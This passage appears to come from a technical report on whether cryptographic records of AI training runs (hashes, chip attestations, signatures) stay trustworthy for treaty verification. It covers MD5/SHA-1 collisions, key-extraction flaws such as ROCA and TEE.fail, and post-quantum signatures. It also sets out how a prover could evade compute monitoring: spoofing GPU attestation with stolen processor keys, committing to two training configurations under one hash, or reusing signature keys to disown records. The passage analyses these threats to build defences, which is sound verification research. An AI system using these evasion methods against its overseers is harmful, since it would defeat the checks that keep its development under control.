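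The next warning came in 2005, nine years after Dobbertin advised moving to SHA-1. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed how to find a SHA-1 collision in fewer than 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times faster than a brute-force search, which takes 2^80. An attack of 2^69 operations was still impractical at the time. Schneier on Security's *SHA-1 Broken* nevertheless described SHA-1 as finished for digital signatures, though not for uses such as HMAC, which authenticates messages with a shared secret key and doesn't rely on collision resistance.

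Researchers then measured their progress by attacking versions of SHA-1 with fewer than its full 80 steps. They found actual collisions for 64 steps using 2^35 calls, for 70 steps using 2^44, for 73 using 2^50.7 and for 75 using 2^57.7. The US standards institute, NIST, deprecated SHA-1 in 2011. In 2013, Stevens published an attack on all 80 steps, requiring an estimated 2^61 calls.

*Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) reported a collision for SHA-1's compression function, found in ten days on 64 GPUs. Based on this result, it projected that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing time. An earlier estimate had projected a cost of about $173,000 in 2018. In response to the new figure, the certificate industry almost immediately dropped a proposal to extend the period for issuing SHA-1 certificates.

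The first public SHA-1 collision came on 15 January 2017, according to *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018). *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) used it to make two PDF files that show different contents but have the same hash. The attack, known as SHAttered, took the equivalent of 2^63.1 SHA-1 calls, using about 6,500 years of CPU time and 100 years of GPU time. This was over four times the theoretical estimate, partly because using GPUs and several data centres is less efficient in practice than in theory. The prover's 20,000 AI chips in the example run would finish the GPU part in two days, even if each were no faster than a 2017 GPU.

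Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin completed the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020, using about 2^63.4 SHA-1 computations over two months on 900 GPUs. The best estimate in 2013 was 2^77.1, about 13,000 times as many. Leurent and Peyrin used the collision to make two encryption keys in different people's names, so that a signature vouching for one key was also valid for the other. NIST requires US federal systems to stop using SHA-1 by 31 December 2030.

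| Event | MD5 | Years since warning | SHA-1 | Years since warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1996 | 0 | 2005 | 0 |
| First full collision | 2004 | 8 | 2017 | 12 |
| First practical forgery | 2008 | 12 | 2020 | 15 |
| Official withdrawal | 2009 to 2011 | 13 to 15 | 2011 (deprecated) to 2030 (retired) | 6 to 25 |

Both MD5 and SHA-1 remained in use after their official retirement dates. In 2017 some systems were still difficult to move off MD5 signatures, and up to a tenth of card payment systems relied on SHA-1 certificates. The test-ban network was still testing a replacement for its SHA-1 signatures in 2018.

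Eight or twelve years is enough time for an archive to rehash its files, if someone is watching for new attacks and has the budget to respond. But MD5 and SHA-1 are a small sample, and their designs are closely related. Both descend from MD4, which dates from 1990 and had full collisions by 1995. The table also omits anything that intelligence services knew and kept secret.

### Collisions and second preimages

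All of the forgeries above relied on collisions. For a sound hash function with n-bit output, finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2) attempts and finding a second preimage takes about 2^n, because a collision search can compare every hash with every other. For example, 2^128 hashes of 256 bits form about 2^255 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256, so a match is quite likely. A second-preimage search makes only 2^128 comparisons with the same number of hashes.

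Quantum computers would reduce both figures. Grover's search algorithm finds a second preimage in about 2^(n/2) steps, and an algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp finds a collision in about 2^(n/3).

| Function | Collision | Second preimage | Collision (quantum) | Second preimage (quantum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (128 bits) | 2^64 | 2^128 | 2^43 | 2^64 |
| SHA-1 (160 bits) | 2^80 | 2^160 | 2^53 | 2^80 |
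| SHA-256 (256 bits) | 2^128 | 2^256 | 2^85 | 2^128 |

The quantum figures overstate the threat. Grover's steps have to run one after another, so a million machines in parallel are only a thousand times faster than one. A machine that performed a billion steps a second, far beyond anything that exists, would need about 10^22 years to find a SHA-256 preimage. The collision algorithm also needs a memory of about 2^85 hashes that a quantum computer can read in superposition. That is nearly a trillion times the size of the example run's checkpoint archive, and nobody knows how to build such a memory at scale. A design flaw is a more serious threat to long-lived hashes than a quantum computer.

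For very large files, finding a second preimage takes fewer operations than the classical figure of 2^n. John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005 that an attacker can target any of the many intermediate states produced in hashing a long file. For an 800-gigabyte checkpoint, which has about 2^33.5 blocks, finding a second preimage for SHA-256 takes around 2^223 operations instead of 2^256. This makes no practical difference, because 2^223 is still far more than the roughly 2^86 operations in the example training run.

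Second-preimage resistance has held up much better than collision resistance. A PC can produce MD5 collisions in seconds, but the best known attack for finding a file that matches a given MD5 hash, from 2009, needs about 2^123 operations. This resistance may not last indefinitely. Researchers published a method for finding MD4 preimages ten years after the first MD4 collisions.

### Reopening a commitment from 2026

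Suppose the prover hashed a file x in 2026 and gave the verifier the result, h. In 2040 someone publishes a fast collision attack on the hash function. The prover now wants to produce a different file, perhaps a training configuration with fewer operations, and claim it was the original.

The collision attack doesn't help the prover find a second input with hash h, because the attacker can't choose the hash that the two colliding files share. The chance that it equals h is 2^−256 for each pair. In the 2017 SHA-1 attack, both PDF files had to contain special blocks that the attackers had computed together. The prover cannot insert such a block into x afterward, because that would change h.

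With a second-preimage attack in 2040, the prover could replace the committed data with different data that has the same hash, and so could a verifier who wanted to frame the prover. The replacement would have to be believable, so the attacker would need to hide some meaningless bytes in it, which would be easy in a checkpoint. Sotirov and colleagues needed a collision block of 204 bytes to forge their certificate authority, which would fill the space of 102 parameters out of 400 billion. Random bytes might give some of those parameters absurd values, but the prover could put the bytes in a comment field or an unused part of the model instead.

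The argument about collisions holds only if h dates from 2026. If the verifier cannot prove when it received h, the prover can make two colliding files in 2040 and claim that the hash is fourteen years old. A trusted timestamp from before the attack would rule this out.

### Two versions prepared in advance

A prover that already has a secret collision attack in 2026 can choose two files with the same hash before it commits. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger demonstrated this with MD5 in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007). They published one hash a year before the election and promised to reveal the matching prediction afterwards, but they had twelve PDF files with that hash, each naming a different winner.

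They built the set by joining files in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on, using eleven chosen-prefix collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and a PC. They started with eight files and added four when the Nobel Peace Prize winner was announced. No file named the other files' candidates. A digital signature on one file was valid for all twelve.

In the same way, a prover could prepare one training configuration for 6.2 × 10^25 operations and another for 1.2 × 10^26, and commit to both with one hash. A trusted time stamp would not help, because it would cover the hash, which both configurations share. Renewing the commitment under a new hash function would bind the prover to one configuration from then on, but the prover could choose which one to submit.

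Flame shows that states develop their own collision attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they are far ahead of public research. Fillinger and Stevens found that Flame's attack was less efficient than the best published method, which needed about 2^44.55 calls, and they saw no sign of superior techniques. Flame's makers may have had better techniques and not needed them, although Fillinger and Stevens saw little reason for the makers to hold them back at the time.

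A verifier can make this kind of cheating harder. If the prover has to hash every file with both SHA-256 and SHA-3, a secret attack on one of them is not enough. The twelve predictions, for example, had the same MD5 hash but different SHA-1 hashes. The verifier can also send a fresh random string that the prover must put in front of the file before hashing it. Any collision prepared earlier then fails, because the string changes the hash function's internal state before it processes the prepared blocks. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a checkpoint takes under seven minutes, so the verifier can demand an answer before a slow attack would finish. Sotirov and colleagues suggested a similar use of random serial numbers for certificates, but called it a band-aid, and it would not stop an attack that takes only seconds.

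An auditor might also catch the prover later. Stevens developed a test that examines a single file for traces of a known MD5 or SHA-1 collision attack, and used it to show that Flame had used one. If a collision attack on SHA-256 became public in 2040, an auditor could look for its traces in files from 2026. The test depends on knowing how the attack works, so a prover with a sufficiently different method could still escape detection.

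### SHA-2 and SHA-3

SHA-256, a distant relative of MD5 and SHA-1, belongs to the SHA-2 family, which NIST introduced in 2001. It processes each block in 64 steps. By the end of 2024, the best practical collision covered 31 of those steps, up from 28 in 2013. When researchers could choose the starting state, as Dobbertin did, they reached 39. Dobbertin's attack covered all 64 steps of MD5, and practical attacks on SHA-1 had reached 64 of its 80 steps more than a decade before the full collision. Measured by steps broken, SHA-256 is not yet as weak as MD5 and SHA-1 were when the first serious warnings about them appeared.

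NIST chose the design of SHA-3 in an open competition, partly because it differs enough from SHA-2 that one discovery would be unlikely to break both. By the end of 2024, the best published collision attacks on SHA-3 reached 6 of its 24 rounds and required more computation than anyone could carry out in practice. Anyone setting up an archive in late 2026 should check for newer results on both SHA-256 and SHA-3. Attacks on SHA-256 have advanced slowly so far, but the first attack on all 80 steps of SHA-1 was published when practical collisions still reached well short of 80 steps.

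## When keys and chips failed but the algorithms held, 2008 to 2025

MD5 and SHA-1 failed because cryptographers found better attacks, and readers of their papers could see the failure coming years ahead. Keys and chips usually fail with much less notice. Between 2008 and 2025, the RSA algorithm, elliptic-curve signatures and the AES cipher all held up, but researchers obtained private keys that depended on them. The causes included a mistaken software change, a chip maker's shortcut and physical access to a server.

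### Debian's predictable keys

A private key is secret only if nobody can guess the random numbers it came from. Weimer (2008) announced on 13 May 2008, in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, that Luciano Bello had found predictable random numbers in Debian, a free Linux-based operating system. Debian's developers had made an incorrect change to OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to generate keys. The flaw dated from September 2006. An affected program could generate only about 32,000 different keys of a given type and length on a given kind of machine, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

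Nobody knows how many keys people had made in those twenty months. Debian fixed the library, but this did not repair existing keys, so the advisory, which Mondoo reproduces more fully, recommended regenerating all of them. Sound keys for the signature algorithm DSA were also at risk if someone had signed with them on an affected machine. A DSA signature, like an ElGamal signature, uses a secret random number, and anyone who guesses that number can calculate the private key.

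An auditor can at least tell which old records are doubtful, because the list of possible keys is short enough for anyone to check whether a public key from 2007 is on it.

### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Czech researchers reported a flaw, called ROCA, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips generated RSA keys with a shortcut that made it possible to calculate the private key from the public one. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 years of processor time and $1,000 of electricity. The flaw had existed since at least 2012. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that it affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including those in passports, access cards and computers.

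If the 20,000 AI chips in the example run had had such a flaw, the verifier could have calculated all their private keys for about $20 million. It could have done this without entering the data centre, because it already had the certificates containing the public keys. The prover could then have disowned every report.

Estonia had 800,000 flawed cards. People used them to log in and sign documents in nearly 5,000 public and private services, most of which could no longer revert to handwritten signatures. Calculating all the keys would have cost about $800 million, but calculating the one key needed to sign as a particular minister would have cost only $1,000.

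Estonia missed the first warning. In June 2017 Austria voided all the certificates that one of its providers had issued before 9 June and sent a letter to the other parties concerned. Postimees reported that Estonia's Information System Authority decided the letter didn't concern the Estonian card, even though it mentioned the RSA algorithm and the card's operating system. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, later claimed to have warned Estonia in June as well. The Estonian agencies disputed this and called the information very vague. They started work only after the Czech researchers contacted them in the last days of August. In its review, the Information System Authority concluded that both the vendors and the international notification system had failed. In its view, the system was designed for incidents that had already done harm.

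Turning off all the cards would have disrupted the whole country. Cybernetica estimated that replacing them would take at least a year, because a new chip would have to be chosen, programmed, certified and bought before the police could issue any cards. The remaining option was to update the existing cards over the internet. Estonian signatures are legally binding only if the card generates its own key and never releases it, so the cards had to generate the new keys themselves. They couldn't generate 3,072-bit RSA keys, but they also supported elliptic curves, which the flaw did not affect. The engineers chose the curve P-384 because operating systems and applications supported it best, although Cybernetica considered some less common curves more secure. The engineers had to decide before the researchers' paper came out.

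Two earlier projects made the replacement plan possible. Estonia already had a remote update system, which it had used to correct badly coded certificates. Its identity service for mobile phones had also moved to elliptic curves some years before, so most signing software could already handle them. The engineers still had to change the card drivers, the file-encryption tool and many websites. Development and testing took most of the time.

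When the researchers published a summary of their findings in October, officials saw no reason to suspend any certificates. They planned to begin updates in November and had sent test cards to service providers, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. In early November, the government suspended 760,000 cards. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said that he knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Estonia had about ten weeks to act after the Czech researchers' warning, whereas eight years passed between Dobbertin's warning about MD5 and the first full collision.

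Other countries revoked their certificates permanently, but Estonia used a suspension that it could lift, so cardholders could renew their certificates from a home computer with a card reader. The update system had never handled so many cards at once, and Cybernetica called this the main weak point.

Estonia revoked the identity-card certificates that people had not renewed by the end of March 2018. Their cards remained valid as photo identity documents but no longer worked for digital signing or logging in. Anyone who wanted those functions back had to apply for a new card. EDRi, a digital-rights organisation, pointed out that the state paid for the repair.

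The Information System Authority acknowledged that Estonia would have fared much worse if its ID cards had not contained several cryptographic libraries. An AI chip may not have a spare algorithm, and nobody can replace a device identity key that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses.

Old signatures kept their value because Estonia had always required time stamps on them, so citizens could show that they had signed a contract before the flaw became public. But the flaw was several years old by then. Someone who secretly discovered it in 2014 could have forged a signature in 2015 and obtained a genuine time stamp for it. Estonian courts may reasonably ignore this possibility for an ordinary contract, but two states arguing about a treaty violation probably would not.

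### Foreshadow and EUCLEAK

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, provide a trusted execution environment inside a processor. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted SGX's attestation keys using software alone. The extracted keys affected millions of devices. Because SGX attestations were then anonymous within large groups of processors, a verifier who knew that one key in a group had leaked could not tell which machine had produced a given signature. The American Technion Society's *Researchers Break Through Intel SGX* (2018) reported that patches for the related attacks on cloud computers were already available when the researchers went public.

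NVIDIA avoids this problem by giving each H100 its own key. The chips are therefore not anonymous, but a verifier who has to count them doesn't want them to be.

EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve software, went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. NinjaLab, a French security company, demonstrated it in 2024 by recovering the private key from a YubiKey, a small device many companies use to secure employee accounts. The attack required about €11,000 of equipment and physical access to the device, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. No reliable count of affected devices exists, but Infineon is one of the biggest makers of security chips.

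SC Media reports that NinjaLab began the disclosure on 19 April and that Infineon had confirmed by 26 July that it had tested a patch. YubiKeys with firmware version 5.7 or later are unaffected, but older keys cannot be updated. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, which companies use to protect important signing keys. A laboratory could well have kept the key for its training logs in one.

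Estonia had moved its Infineon cards to elliptic curves seven years earlier. Those cards may not have contained the affected code, and an attacker would have needed physical possession of the card, which made the attack much harder than ROCA. Still, an emergency replacement can have an undiscovered flaw of its own, and an evaluator's certificate is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### The attacks of 2025 and attested GPUs

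In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments of server processors, all of which required physical access. In one, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used hardware costing less than €50 against both Intel and AMD processors. Another, WireTap, extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX for under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware.

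The most serious of the three attacks for AI training is TEE.fail. In the paper of that name, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust rating, again for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. They also recovered signing keys from inside a protected machine on AMD's newest server processors. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. A report reproduced in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes.

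TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from any NVIDIA chip. A GPU in confidential mode works with a protected virtual machine on an ordinary processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how the verifier checks a report from the GPU and one from the processor. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen processor key to present a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, and so passed attestation while the work ran without any protection.

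In the example run, the number of chips remains the best-supported figure, because the reports still show that 20,000 genuine GPUs signed something. The running time and the rate of computation both depend on the logging software, and the reports' link to that software is no longer reliable if it runs on the processor. With eight GPUs per server, the prover has 2,500 servers, and one technician spending 15 minutes on each could extract all their keys in 26 days of continuous work.

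| Case | What an attacker could obtain | Reported cost | Age of the flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, 2008 | Private keys made on Debian systems | Negligible | 20 months | New software and new keys |
| ROCA, 2017 | RSA keys from at least a billion chips | $1,000 per key | At least 5 years | New keys, or new cards |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | SGX attestation keys | No special equipment | About 3 years | Patches |
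| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Elliptic-curve keys from Infineon devices | €11,000 of equipment | 14 years | Patch for new devices |
| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025 | Attestation keys and protected data from servers | Under €50 to under $1,000 | About 4 years | None for most existing processors |

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires hardware changes. Intel says an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but its *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those same processor generations as affected by TEE.fail.

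### Whose building is it?

Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Intel noted that it had said so in 2021, and it declined to enter WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical access.

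This is a fair defence of the products, which are meant for customers such as a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. The bank can expect the company to guard its buildings, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes that the company's reputation also gives it a reason not to attack its customers.

In a check on AI training, however, the party under suspicion controls the building. The prover can open a server unobserved because its own guards decide who enters. Even so, some proposals for attesting to AI models, such as *PAL*M* (2026), follow the chipmakers in leaving physical attacks on hardware out of scope.

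Some blockchain networks have already faced this problem, because they admitted any machine that passed attestation, whoever owned it. The Ritual developer found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them afterwards. A treaty verifier has at least as much reason to be careful, since a state attacker has more time and money than hobbyists with a realistic budget of $1,000.

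Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that can withstand a state with physical access was substantial but narrowing. The 2025 attacks are hard to reconcile with a narrowing gap, since they cut the known cost of breaking commercial attestation through physical access by a factor of 170.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for another attack that required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as an extra layer of defence. Restricting physical access doesn't prevent every attack, however. In May 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported using software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

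### Guards, seals, inspectors and other chips

Guards make physical attacks much harder. The Ritual developer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and argues that an attack there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. *Proof of Cloud* proposes combining the usual attestation with a statement signed by the cloud provider, so that a customer knows the machine is in a guarded building. Intel has published a similar scheme in which the server's owner provides the signed statement.

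If the provider is also the prover, such a statement only confirms that the party being inspected controls the server. The guards would have to work for the verifier or for both sides jointly, or the chips would have to be in a third country that both trust. Even then, the manufacturer might be a weak point. The Ritual developer suspects, without direct evidence, that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they sell and that the US government could compel them to hand them over. A Chinese prover would surely raise this if American inspectors accused it of something.

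Tamper evidence is a more modest goal than an enclosure that nobody can open. Ansari recommends it as the standard for AI chips and compares it with the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most ambitious version, which would enclose each AI chip with a second processor that checks its work. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. This would strongly deter tampering, but an earthquake or a technician's mistake might also destroy expensive chips. According to the paper, reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

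When Baker and colleagues describe certificates for AI workloads, they assume tamper-evident secure boot, a start-up procedure that reveals changed firmware. The 2025 attacks suggest that an inspector would want to seal the whole server, including its memory, and not only the chip and its firmware. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out one of these attacks, Battering RAM, "without leaving any trace".

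Inspectors could also count the chips, check their serial numbers and look for modifications, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses. They wouldn't need to open every server. If the prover had modified 25 of the 2,500 servers, opening 100 at random would give inspectors about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and opening 280 would raise this to 95 percent. This works only if the modification is still there. The technician can remove the equipment after a 15-minute visit, and the copied key will still work.

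*TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsements between different trusted execution environments as a defence against physical attacks. The benefit depends on who controls the other machines. If they are all in the prover's building, the prover can steal their keys in the same way and forge their endorsements. A checking machine held by the verifier would help more. As the Ritual developer notes, if several operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a false result. But each additional operator that holds secret data adds another place where it can leak, and a laboratory will not want to give its training data to a rival state.

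### When did the thief get the key?

Suppose a copy of one chip's attestation key turns up in 2040, and investigators establish that someone stole it in 2035. As with a broken signature scheme, the chip's reports with trusted time stamps from before 2035 are still good. All its other reports are doubtful, including genuine ones made after the theft.

Usually nobody will know what year a key was stolen, because the owner still has the key, the chip works as before, and the thief has no reason to reveal the theft. It could have happened at any time between the chip's manufacture and 2040. A time stamp from 2026 proves that a report existed in 2026, but not that the key was still secret then.

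Keys weakened by ROCA or the Debian flaw were easier to identify than stolen keys, because auditors can recognise them from the public keys alone. They can't detect theft this way because it doesn't change the key.

The manufacturer's trust rating doesn't prove that a machine's keys are safe either, since Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines with the highest rating. An archived response from a manufacturer's server shows what the manufacturer believed on the day the server sent it.

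An intact seal can narrow the range. If inspectors sealed the server before the key could be stolen and found the seal unbroken in March 2027, any physical theft must have happened after that. A report with a time stamp from 2026 would then predate the theft:

signing ≤ time stamp < last intact seal ≤ theft.

This can convince anyone in 2046 only if the archive keeps the inspection reports and the building's access records, with their own time stamps. The argument also assumes nobody can replace the seal unnoticed, and it does not cover thefts by software, which leave the seal intact.

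If the prover stole the key, it may have done so before the training run began, in which case time stamps don't help. The verifier can prevent this only by sealing the servers before the prover takes delivery, or at least by watching their installation. The verifier would have had to do this in 2026, because a seal added later provides no evidence of what happened before it.

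## How post-quantum standards were chosen and tested, 2016 to 2026

NIST began looking for replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in 2016 and was still testing candidates ten years later, whereas Estonia's engineers had only a few weeks to choose a replacement algorithm. NIST started early because Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind both types of signature. A signature that has to stay reliable until 2046 should therefore be post-quantum, meaning that it is designed to resist attack by such a computer.

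### The call for proposals

In its 2016 notice, NIST promised a public process like those that had produced the AES cipher and the SHA-3 hash function. Designers had to publish their schemes along with the attacks they knew of and an estimate of how much computation each attack would take. Anyone could then try to break the schemes. NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 into the first round. It kept 26 for the second round in 2019 and 15 for the third in 2020.

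NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* assumes that an attacker can collect up to 2^64 signatures on messages of their choice before attempting a forgery. The example run's 1.8 million reports, or about 2^21, are far below that limit.

The work needed to attack a new scheme is hard to estimate exactly, so NIST compared each scheme with older ones that cryptographers understand better. A scheme belongs to a security category if breaking it would take at least as much computation as the category's reference task.

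| Category | Reference task | Cost on ordinary computers, in logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a 128-bit AES key | 2^143 |
| 2 | Find a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2^146 |
| 3 | Find a 192-bit AES key | 2^207 |
| 4 | Find a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2^210 |
| 5 | Find a 256-bit AES key | 2^272 |

The category 2 figure, for example, comes from a collision search of 2^128 hashes at roughly 2^18 gates each. The number of gates a quantum attack needs depends on how long the machine can run. NIST estimated that finding a 128-bit AES key takes 2^170 / D quantum gates, where D is the number of gates the machine performs in sequence. The designs envisioned in 2016 could perform about 2^40 sequential gates in a year, so a year-long attack would need 2^130 gates in total, spread over an enormous number of machines.

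A category reflects only the best published attack. NIST asked designers to offer at least one version above category 3 as a margin against future discoveries. This margin helps if attacks improve gradually, as they did with SHA-1, but it may be useless against a new kind of attack.

### From 82 submissions to three standards

In July 2022 NIST chose Kyber for encryption and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It published three draft standards in August 2023. A reader pointed out in NIST's *Public Comments on draft FIPS 204* (2023) that some signature sizes were wrong, and NIST acknowledges the mistake in its *Historical FAQs*.

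NIST published the final standards on 13 August 2024. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, derived from Kyber; FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, derived from Dilithium; and FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, derived from SPHINCS+. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes ML-DSA as the primary signature standard and SLH-DSA as a backup that uses different mathematics. A standard derived from Falcon was to follow.

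Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all use structured lattices, which are grids of points with extra algebraic symmetry, so one mathematical discovery could damage all three. NIST kept four other encryption schemes under review, and in March 2025 it selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains why NIST chose HQC over its closest rival, BIKE. Both schemes occasionally fail to decrypt a valid message, and an attacker can learn about the key by observing which messages fail. HQC's estimated failure rate had stayed stable, while errors in BIKE's estimates had led to attacks as late as the fourth round.

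HQC cannot produce signatures, so it would help keep checkpoints secret but would not help authenticate a chip's report. NIST opened a separate call for signatures in September 2022 to find alternatives to structured lattices, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. Moody's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024) listed the fourteen candidates that advanced from the first round. In May 2026, NIST narrowed these to nine, as reported in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* by Moody, Alagic and colleagues: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV.

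In its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST says it expects the next round to take about two years. A reply to the announcement quotes NIST as saying it is unlikely to standardise MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA or UOV without yet another round. All four use systems of quadratic equations. A designer who wants to put a signature algorithm into a chip soon will probably have to choose one that NIST has already approved.

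### How hash-based and lattice signatures work

A hash-based signature needs only a hash function. To sign a digit d between 0 and 15, the signer picks a secret random string, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. The signature is the string hashed d times, and the verifier hashes it another 15 − d times and checks that the result matches the published value. Anyone could hash a signed 6 once more to get a signed 7, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls when a digit rises. A 256-bit message hash has 64 digits and the checksum adds three, so the full signature contains 67 strings of 32 bytes. Each set of secret strings can safely sign only one message, so the signer prepares many sets and joins their public values in a hash tree, whose root is the long-term public key. In LMS and XMSS, the signer keeps a counter to avoid using a set twice. SLH-DSA needs no counter because it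 picks an unpredictable position in a very large tree and signs there with a method that tolerates a few repeats.

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) bases the security of SLH-DSA on the difficulty of finding preimages and on several related properties of the hash function. This is encouraging for long-lived records because MD5 has resisted preimage attacks for much longer than it resisted collision attacks.

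A lattice signature such as ML-DSA hides the private key in equations with small errors. The public key consists of a matrix A and the vector t = A·s₁ + s₂, where the secret vectors s₁ and s₂ contain only small numbers. Without the errors in s₂, anyone could find s₁ by solving linear equations. To sign, the signer picks a random vector y of fairly small numbers, hashes a rounded version of A·y together with the message to get a challenge c, and calculates z = y + c·s₁. The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which equals A·y − c·s₂. Since c·s₂ is small, the result is almost A·y, and the verifier can check that it leads to the same challenge. Some values of z would reveal information about s₁, so the signer discards them and tries again. Signing with ML-DSA-65, the middle version, takes about five attempts on average. Forging a signature should require solving one of two lattice problems, called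 MLWE and SelfTargetMSIS. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) calls the second a nonstandard variant of a better-known problem.

The structure in these lattices saves space. In ML-DSA-65, the matrix has 6 × 5 entries, each a polynomial with 256 coefficients, so it can be stored as 7,680 numbers. An unstructured matrix of the same dimensions would need nearly two million. Nobody has shown that this structure makes ML-DSA easy to break, but it is an additional property that attackers could try to exploit.

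The random vector y also creates a problem for a prover who has to install a rival state's signing device. One message has many valid ML-DSA signatures, so the device could send hidden information through its choice of signature, as in Simmons's subliminal channel. The standard allows a version without fresh randomness, but ordinary verification accepts signatures from both versions and can't reveal which one the device used.

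### What larger signatures would cost

The ML-DSA sizes below come from Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA*, and the SLH-DSA sizes come from Project Eleven's *SLH-DSA*. The LMS and XMSS versions use trees of height 20, which allow about a million signatures per key. The last column shows the total space needed for one signature on each of the example run's 1.8 million reports.

| Scheme | Category | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | 1.8 million signatures |
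|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, curve P-256 | Not post-quantum | 64 | 64 | 0.1 GB |
| LMS | – | 56 | 1,772 | 3.2 GB |
| XMSS | – | 68 | 2,820 | 5.1 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 4.4 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 6.0 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 8.3 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1 | 32 | 7,856 | 14 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 5 | 64 | 29,792 | 54 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 5 | 64 | 49,856 | 90 GB |

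Even the largest signatures would be tiny compared with 1.7 petabytes of checkpoints. Size is more of a problem for monitoring equipment with fixed message formats. Signing time may also matter. According to NIST, SLH-DSA-128s needs 2.2 million hash calls per signature, or about 0.2 seconds on a server processor. A security processor inside a GPU would be slower, but even a minute per signature would be acceptable for a chip that answers one challenge a day.

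In April 2026, NIST proposed six more versions of SLH-DSA with smaller signatures, intended for software, firmware and certificates (NIST, 2026). Each key can safely sign only 2^24 messages, about 16.8 million, and NIST requires users to keep each key within that limit. A device that signed one log entry per second would reach it in 194 days.

These limits rely on the signer wanting its signatures to remain secure, but a prover that might later want to disown its records has a reason to exceed them. With LMS or XMSS, it could sign two messages with the same secret strings and then argue that anyone could have used the pair to forge a signature on a third. Each signature contains its position in the tree, so an auditor can detect the reuse if the archive holds both. The verifier should also require the counter to be kept in hardware the prover can't reset or copy.

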